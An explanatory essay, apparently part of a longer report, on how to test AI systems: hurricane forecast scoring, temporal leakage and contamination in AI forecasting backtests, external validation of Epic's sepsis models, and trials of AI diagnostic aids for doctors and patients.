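Weather forecasters learn much sooner whether they were right. During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours, covering the storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. Track error is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. The NHC publishes the individual errors of its Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so anyone trying to outperform it can see how accurate they need to be.

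In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) launched Weather Lab, a public website that shows its AI models' live cyclone forecasts beside those of physics-based models. The site also offered more than two years of past predictions for outsiders to analyse.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in 2026 up to 6 September. DeepMind's model had the lowest track error of any publicly available model in the comparison, and its five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%. On wind intensity, the model did only about as well as the official forecast, and an NHC tool that blends several models did better than both.

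Isaias, the season's only Atlantic hurricane, struck Destin, Florida, in October. Traditional models had forecast landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) says that three days ahead, DeepMind's model came closest on where the storm would land and was within a few hours on when. Two leading traditional systems forecast landfall at least a day too late. But NHC director Michael Brennan says in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

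These forecasts were made before anyone could know the outcome, and the official forecast they were compared with was among the best in the world. But the NHC began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended tools in 2026, as its operations chief told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Because the official forecast already reflected some of the AI's skill, the model's lead over forecasters without AI would probably have been larger.

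Besides aiming for accuracy, the NHC's forecasters change a forecast gradually, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. Lowry notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy for this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts had much smaller errors than the NHC's but at first jumped around far more. Average track error favours the AI here but doesn't measure how stable the forecasts were, which matters to an emergency manager.

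The small number of Atlantic storms is a bigger weakness in the evidence. The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and most were brief. McNoldy (2026), in *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season*, puts the season's storm energy, a measure that combines strength and duration, at 16% of average. Isaias alone supplied 37% of the season's total. Only five Atlantic storms had formed by 6 September, and the longest-lived of the season, which lasted five days, came later. A five-day forecast can be scored only if the storm still exists five days later. The 30% figure must therefore come almost entirely from the Pacific, where El Niño, a warming of the ocean, had produced a very busy season.

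The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms in the whole of 2026, as Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports. Each one generates many forecasts, but if a model misjudges the winds steering a storm on Monday morning, it will probably still misjudge them on Monday afternoon. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

Effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

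Here n is the number of forecasts, m the number per storm, and r the correlation between errors on the same storm. If there are 20 storms with 20 forecasts each and r is 0.5, the 400 forecasts give only about as much information as 38 independent ones.

Earlier seasons also provide evidence. DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, whose abstract appears in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, tested the model on cyclones around the world from 2023 to 2025 and found that it gave, on average, at least a day more warning than leading models. The National Hurricane Center's (NHC) report on 2025, however, found that official track forecasts generally beat most models and that DeepMind's was only slightly better at short range, whereas Lowry says the model beat the official forecasts at most ranges that year. The 2026 scores are also preliminary, since the NHC re-examines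 every storm after the season and usually publishes its full assessment the following spring. Still, two years of live results make DeepMind's lead on track hard to dismiss as luck, though the evidence for a lead on intensity is much weaker.

The live results exposed a weakness in a European AI model. In 2025 it predicted storm tracks well, but its intensity forecasts were less accurate than simply assuming an average storm. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to a third in backtests on the 2025 season. Those storms had already exposed the problem, so only new storms can show whether the correction works.

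### Waiting, short horizons and bold guesses

Paleka and colleagues call live forecasting the gold standard for testing AI forecasters but consider it impractical for judging new models quickly. Waiting for outcomes matters much less when they arrive within days, as they do for storms. NHC science officer Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service (2026) that the center treated 2025 as a season of experimentation. Forecasters began using the AI models as guidance while they gained experience with them. Users can sometimes come to rely on a system gradually as its record grows.

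Waiting for outcomes also skews which questions get scored. A year-long contest can only score events that resolve within the year, and skill at predicting those may not extend to the next decade. Scoring longer questions as they resolve can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether a different event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 3% chance of happening in any given year. About 260 will eventually happen. After two years, about 59 will have happened, and none of the others can count as a "no" until the ten years are up. A system that answered 100% to every question would have a perfect score so far. Organisers can avoid this by scoring each question only when its deadline passes, but then they must wait the full ten years. Past-casting, which tests models trained only on old data on the decades that followed, is faster, but testers must again rule out leaks.

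Fixing forecasts in advance doesn't stop entrants from gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest in which many questions depend on one evenly matched election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to all of them and scores 0.25, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. A gambler picks a winner and answers as if the result were certain. If the election decides every question, the gambler scores either 0 or 1, for an expected score of 0.5. The gambler is the worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time. With many such entrants, a gambler will probably finish first. The remedy is to run more rounds on unrelated events, which means waiting longer for a verdict.

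### Forecasts that change what happens

Predictions about people can change the outcome, unlike forecasts of a hurricane's path or CASP entrants' predictions of how a protein folds. Suppose a hospital system correctly gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of deteriorating. If nobody acts, 80 deteriorate and the Brier score is 0.16. If nurses see the warnings and prevent half of those cases, 40 deteriorate and the score worsens to 0.40, so the system looks badly calibrated even though it helped 40 people. A system can also look more accurate than it is, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because it predicts death.

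The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument that fitted data can deserve more trust than predicted data, because someone who has announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent the results. CASP reduces this danger by having laboratories determine the structures independently of the entrants, but a company that forecasts its own product's success has no such separation.

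Organisers can deal with both problems by keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. A hospital can run a new system silently for a few months, recording its warnings without showing them to staff, and then score them against what happened. Patients in those months don't benefit from the warnings, which becomes harder to justify the better the system seems. Once staff see the warnings, the hospital can no longer judge the system by its forecasting score alone and needs a controlled experiment in which only some patients' nurses see them.

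## Does success on past cases carry over to new ones?

Defenders of backtests and of live forecasts agree that a system should be tested on outcomes it doesn't know, but they disagree about how often a test on past events does this. A score can be too high because the answers leaked into the test. It can also be accurate for the old cases but a poor guide to new ones, because the questions, patients or conditions have changed. Most of the evidence on leaks comes from forecasting, and some of the best evidence on changed conditions comes from hospitals.

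### How answers leak into a backtest

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after a backtest's as-of date reaches the system and raises its score. Sometimes the system can deduce the answer just from knowing that the question has already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no.

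Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early, so their answers could be deduced without forecasting. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which testers could score early only if the answer was yes. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. Suppose an AI forecaster's Brier score is 0.15 when it has to forecast every answer. If it can deduce 10% of the answers instead, its score improves to 0.135 with no gain in skill. People who forecast before the event had no such help. Testers can prevent this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

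Questions written after the event can also reveal their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset built from news articles asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers, which look only for simple patterns, got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

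Search engines are a larger problem. Many AI forecasters look up news before they answer, and testers usually rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They set Google's filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

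Some of the pages had changed since publication. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with new links beside them, such as a 2016 story about North Korea next to a headline about a missile test in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal an answer by leaving something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

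El Lahib and colleagues measured how much these pages helped. On 93 questions from 2025, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. When it saw only pages with major leaks, its score was 0.108. The difference overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. They also showed the model the leaky pages alone, whereas a real search would have mixed them with dozens of clean ones.

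Removing the leaky pages doesn't fully recreate what a forecaster would have found at the time. A page may have pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated, so discarding it can help the system avoid a mistake that a forecaster might have made. Search engines also rank old pages using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

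A model may also have learned about test events in training, even if they happened after its stated cutoff. Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, and don't guarantee that it knows nothing later. The stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages can add more recent information. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was in November. The model then gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They allow that this could have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit. They advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

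A model can also copy human forecasts that it saw in training or found in a search. This undermines any claim that the model matches human forecasters independently, even though those forecasts don't reveal the outcome.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge reduces leaks from memory but doesn't stop them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured the effect with nine models and 477 questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The models did better on the older questions. Telling them to use only what people knew before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. The researchers suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress.

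Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Models trained to reason step by step kept to the date limit in 98.8% of their written explanations, but their remaining gap was larger than that of other models (0.097 versus 0.067).

Metaculus forecasters found the newer questions about as difficult as the older ones, scoring 0.243 and 0.232 respectively. Two models with different training cutoffs were also compared on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model's training data could have covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

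### Why older questions can look easier without a leak

Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it memorized some of the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can flag a model that memorized none of them.

Researchers scored five leading models, each only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after that model's training cutoff, so no outcome could have been in its training data. They then split each model's questions at the middle date, treated that date as if it were the cutoff, and compared the two halves. Measured by Brier score relative to the human crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061.

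The explanation is that a model's training data are more useful for forecasting events that come soon after the data end. Training data that end in August include that month's polls, which help the model forecast an election in October more than one the following June. Zhang and Stadie call this advantage recency. It is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as a leak.

Collecting more questions doesn't help to separate the effect of leaks from the effect of recency. Suppose a model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on questions from after it, where lower is better. Recency might account for the whole difference, in which case nothing leaked. Or the model might have scored 0.17 on the older questions without leaks, so that leaks improved its score by 0.05. If it would have scored 0.20, leaks improved its score by 0.08. More questions would make both measured scores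 more precise but would not show what the model would have scored without leaks. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leaks.

### A small leak can improve a score a lot

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. They assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from what the model would honestly have said to the truth:

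Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Subtracting the outcome from both sides shows that the error shrinks to (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² times its honest value. The share saved is therefore:

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leaked information, the event happens, and the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5). The forecast becomes 0.7, and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a 75% reduction. With w = 0.3, the reduction is still 51%. Even a vague memory of the outcome can therefore improve a model's score a lot.

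How much a leak reduces the error also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given 0.9 to an event that happened, its squared error would have been only 0.01, and even a perfect leak can reduce it by no more than that. Leaks help most when the model would otherwise have given the actual outcome a low probability. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of how much leaks inflate a score.

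To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only the first copy's articles gave the outcomes. A single article with the outcome improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the second's, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions, where the model had learned less from the articles.

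### Two ways to measure a leak

Scores alone are not enough to tell leaks from recency, but Zhang and Stadie show that outside information makes this possible. One method is to look for a jump in error at the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If a model's error rises by 0.005 a month on either side of the cutoff but jumps by 0.05 at the cutoff, the jump is probably due to a leak. This assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at that date and that the developer has stated the date correctly. The method also measures leaks only for events close to the cutoff, which may be unusual because the press had less time to write about them before training ended.

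The other method is difference-in-differences, which He and colleagues used to study programmers. It compares the tested model with a clean model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. If the tested model's score is 0.05 worse on newer questions than on older ones, and the clean model's is 0.03 worse, the estimated leak is 0.02. This assumes that recency would have helped both models equally, and choosing a weak clean model breaks that assumption. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the estimated leak in a much newer model rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, which had a more similar record on clean questions, they found no significant leak.

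The results for leading models are mostly reassuring but imprecise. Five models that looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison showed no significant leak after adjustment for a clean model. But the smallest leak the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and the differences between top forecasters are often much smaller.

They did find one jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, by comparing its backtest with archived live forecasts from related models. The jump is good evidence of a leak but only a rough measure of its size. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with two other models gave a smaller jump that could have been due to chance. In the experiment with planted leaks, the measured jump (0.052) was also about twice the true inflation (0.024). Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made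 the model lean towards "no" on later questions and worsened its scores on them.

### Benchmark questions in training data

Tests that involve no forecasting can leak too. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Zhang and Stadie re-analysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose makers put benchmark material in the training data of only some of them. One copy of a test document raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40.

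Hubble shows what contamination can do, but not how common it is in commercial models. Zhang and Stadie tested two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,055 programming problems dated by the contest where each first appeared. They compared both with models trained on data up to 2025. The relative success rate fell at each model's own training cutoff, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude, with no significant fall at the other dates tested. Both models are now old, but a newer one could have the same problem with newer questions. This check works only on benchmarks that record when their questions became public.

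### Two claims to match the best human forecasts

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot was right on 87.7% of 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question. They called it superhuman because crowds usually beat individuals.

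The backtest relied on a search date limit and on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, according to Halawi's results quoted in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset.

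FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* adds that the bot beat the crowd only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. Halawi's test was informal, and it doesn't prove that leaks caused the original result, because a one-question lead could easily be luck. It does show that the bot's parity with the crowd didn't carry over to a larger set of questions.

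Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, made a more careful claim. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent then looks up facts they disagree on, and a final correction makes the combined forecast less cautious. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076, slightly ahead of the median superforecaster answer at 0.1110, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also applied the correction to the superforecasters' answers to make the comparison fair, and the system stayed ahead.

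Alur and colleagues also looked for leaks, and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing everything that an AI judge had flagged worsened the score by 0.0002, and replacing the forecast on every heavily flagged question with 50% worsened it by 0.0007. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034. But in a sample of 502 results that people checked by hand, the judge caught 16 leaks and missed 9. Checking search results also could not show what the underlying models remembered.

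The system was less impressive on a harder backtest of 322 prediction-market questions, each asked at five dates. It scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, slightly better than either, so the system's forecasts still seemed to contain some information that the market price did not.

Alur and colleagues then made live forecasts in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the 95% confidence interval for the system's lead would run from about −0.03 to 0.05. Confirming a lead as small as the 0.0034 over superforecasters would take about 7,500 independent questions. The live test also included no superforecasters, so it couldn't show whether the system matched them.

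Without search, the system's live score was 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time, so its skill depended heavily on finding current news. Search is also the part of the system most exposed to leaks in a backtest.

### The Epic sepsis model

Good results can fail to carry over even without leaks. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

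In 2021, Wong and others published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. About 66 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. At the alarm level they tested, the model flagged 22 of those 66 (33%) and missed 44. It also raised false alarms for about 160 other patients, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined that study with others in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. External validation means testing a system on data from places or times that its developer did not use. They found enough of these studies to compare five Epic tools with the company's own figures.

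| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so a developer's results on past patients can carry over. Some of the declines may also reflect unusual patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only people with cancer, and the third, a much larger study of people aged 65 and over, found an AUROC of 0.82. The sepsis AUROCs varied even among ordinary hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 in one group of nine. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier outside tests.

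Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotic treatment as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may partly have repeated the doctors' own suspicions. An AI forecaster that copies a prediction market has a similar weakness.

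Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 new hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. This time Epic's claim largely held up. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's internal tests, and the second version did better than the first at every site.

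An alarm setting from one hospital would still have worked badly at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to sound the alarm at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### What defenders of backtests can answer

Defenders of backtests reply that testers can find and remove most leaks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into separate claims, check when each became public, and measure how much each one moves the forecast. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, later information got through date-filtered search and accounted for 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind the forecasts. A system that checked each claim and replaced the leaked ones reduced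 this share to between 3% and 4%.

On older questions, the same system cut the leaked share for one model from 13.1% to 1.8%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from leaked information. Testers can also save copies of web pages before the outcome is known and let the model search only those. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. FutureSearch has built such a collection but uses today's Google to rank the pages, so the ranking may still reflect later events.

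Defenders can also point to systems that did well on past cases and then on new ones, such as Epic's second sepsis model and Google DeepMind's hurricane model. The AIA Forecaster's live results are encouraging too, but Stadie co-authored the report on those results as well as both papers on measuring leaks, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. More importantly, nobody has counted how many systems did well on past cases but failed on new ones, and developers have little reason to publicise the failures.

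Backtests are more reliable when a developer compares two versions of a system that share the same training data and search tool. Any leaked answers help both versions, so much of the effect cancels out. Comparing an old model with a new one is riskier because the new model's training data usually extend to a later date and may contain more of the answers, so it can appear to forecast better when it is only recalling more of them.

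The size of the claimed lead also matters, because Zhang and Stadie's methods could miss a leak that improves a system's score by 0.05. A system that beat its comparator by 0.10 in a backtest would still be ahead without that gain, but one with a lead as small as the AIA Forecaster's over superforecasters, about 0.003, would not.

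## Does a system that does well alone help the people who use it?

Even a score that holds up on new cases may only measure how well a system works alone. Most medical AI advises a doctor or a patient, who then decides what to do. People who think test scores are enough expect better advice to lead to better decisions, while those who demand trials doubt it. Medical researchers have tested this question more fully than anyone else.

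### An AI that outscored doctors on simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the patient and asks for more information, such as a symptom or a test result. A separate AI model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests worth their cost.

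The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Journal cases | US emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% correct | 80% correct |
| Generalist doctors without reference materials | 22% | – |
| Doctors with textbooks and web search | 36% | – |
| Doctors in the emergency comparison | – | 47% |

Microsoft described the tool as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, but that figure compares it with generalists who could not look anything up. It was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up. 박 also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, whereas the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners. Even so, the gap between 83% and 36% is large and is strong evidence that the system can diagnose difficult cases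 when it gets accurate answers to its questions.

Real patients forget things and misunderstand questions. The simulation also had no doctor who might reject the system's diagnosis, and no treatment followed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

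### Doctors who had the AI's help

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial of whether GPT-4 improves the reasoning of doctors who use it. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six complex written cases and let half the doctors, chosen at random, use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference tools. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

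The ALLIANCE trial reached a similar result in 2026 with Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 doctors at seven hospitals in two countries worked on complex rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either the software or conventional search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional tools. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99 (p = 0.98), where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

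Doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Yesil Science warns that such tools could speed up confident mistakes, and the researchers found overconfidence and over-reliance. But a busy hospital would gain a lot from equal accuracy in less than half the time. The trial supports the claim that the software saves time, but not that it makes doctors more accurate than a search engine does.

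Some arithmetic shows how a doctor can gain so little from a better adviser. Suppose a doctor working alone would get 74 of 100 cases right, and an AI would get 92 right. The AI is right on 22 of the 26 cases the doctor would miss, and wrong on 4 of the 74 the doctor would get right. With the AI's help, the doctor's score is:

74 + (useful corrections accepted) − (wrong advice accepted)

| How the doctor uses the advice | Useful corrections accepted, out of 22 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 4 | Cases right |
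|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of it | 22 | 4 | 92 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 22 | 0 | 96 |
| Ignores nearly all of it | 2 | 0 | 76 |
| Follows some, including all the wrong advice | 6 | 4 | 76 |

A doctor who ignores the system's good advice and one who is easily misled by its bad advice can both score 76. A hospital that knows only the score can't tell whether to encourage a doctor to listen to the system or warn them about its mistakes. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

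### Patients who ask a chatbot

Members of the public may also not know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

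When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts showed two places where the benefit disappeared. Users often left out important details, so the chatbot had an incomplete description of the case. And when a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, users often did not include it in their final answer.

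The researchers also had an AI model play the user. These simulated users did better than the real ones, which is a reason to be careful with the MAI-DxO result, where an AI model also supplied the patient's details. However, the participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully. The chatbots also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user has left out.

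### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

The largest body of evidence on a chatbot-style model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but can overrule.

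*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better with almost the same tool. This trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who had learned from the tool would still use those lessons when treating patients without it.

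| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) |
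| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days with AI, 4.3% without; no significant difference | Treatment failure in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm, such as a missed diagnosis or death. Failures were slightly more common with AI in the raw figures but less common after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 of the AI group's and 585 of the control group's.

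NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio. A reader could easily mistake it for a fall in the number of failures, but the number did not fall. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

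Clinicians ignored much of the good advice. In the trial, six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Penda had the same problem in the earlier rollout. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a serious warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians in the comparison group, whose warnings the software recorded but didn't show. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month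 (−3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterwards. Penda's engineers also made the tool faster during that month, so the improvement can't all be attributed to coaching. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is the better guide to the results an ordinary clinic would get.

All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Like the programmers in METR's trial, they never saw how the same work would have gone without AI.

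### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Researchers measure intermediate outcomes, such as the number of errors in a clinician's notes, because they expect them to affect health. The final outcome is what the patient cares about. Intermediate outcomes are quicker to measure and change more often, so a study can detect a difference with fewer patients. The Penda studies show how large the gap between intermediate and final outcomes can be.

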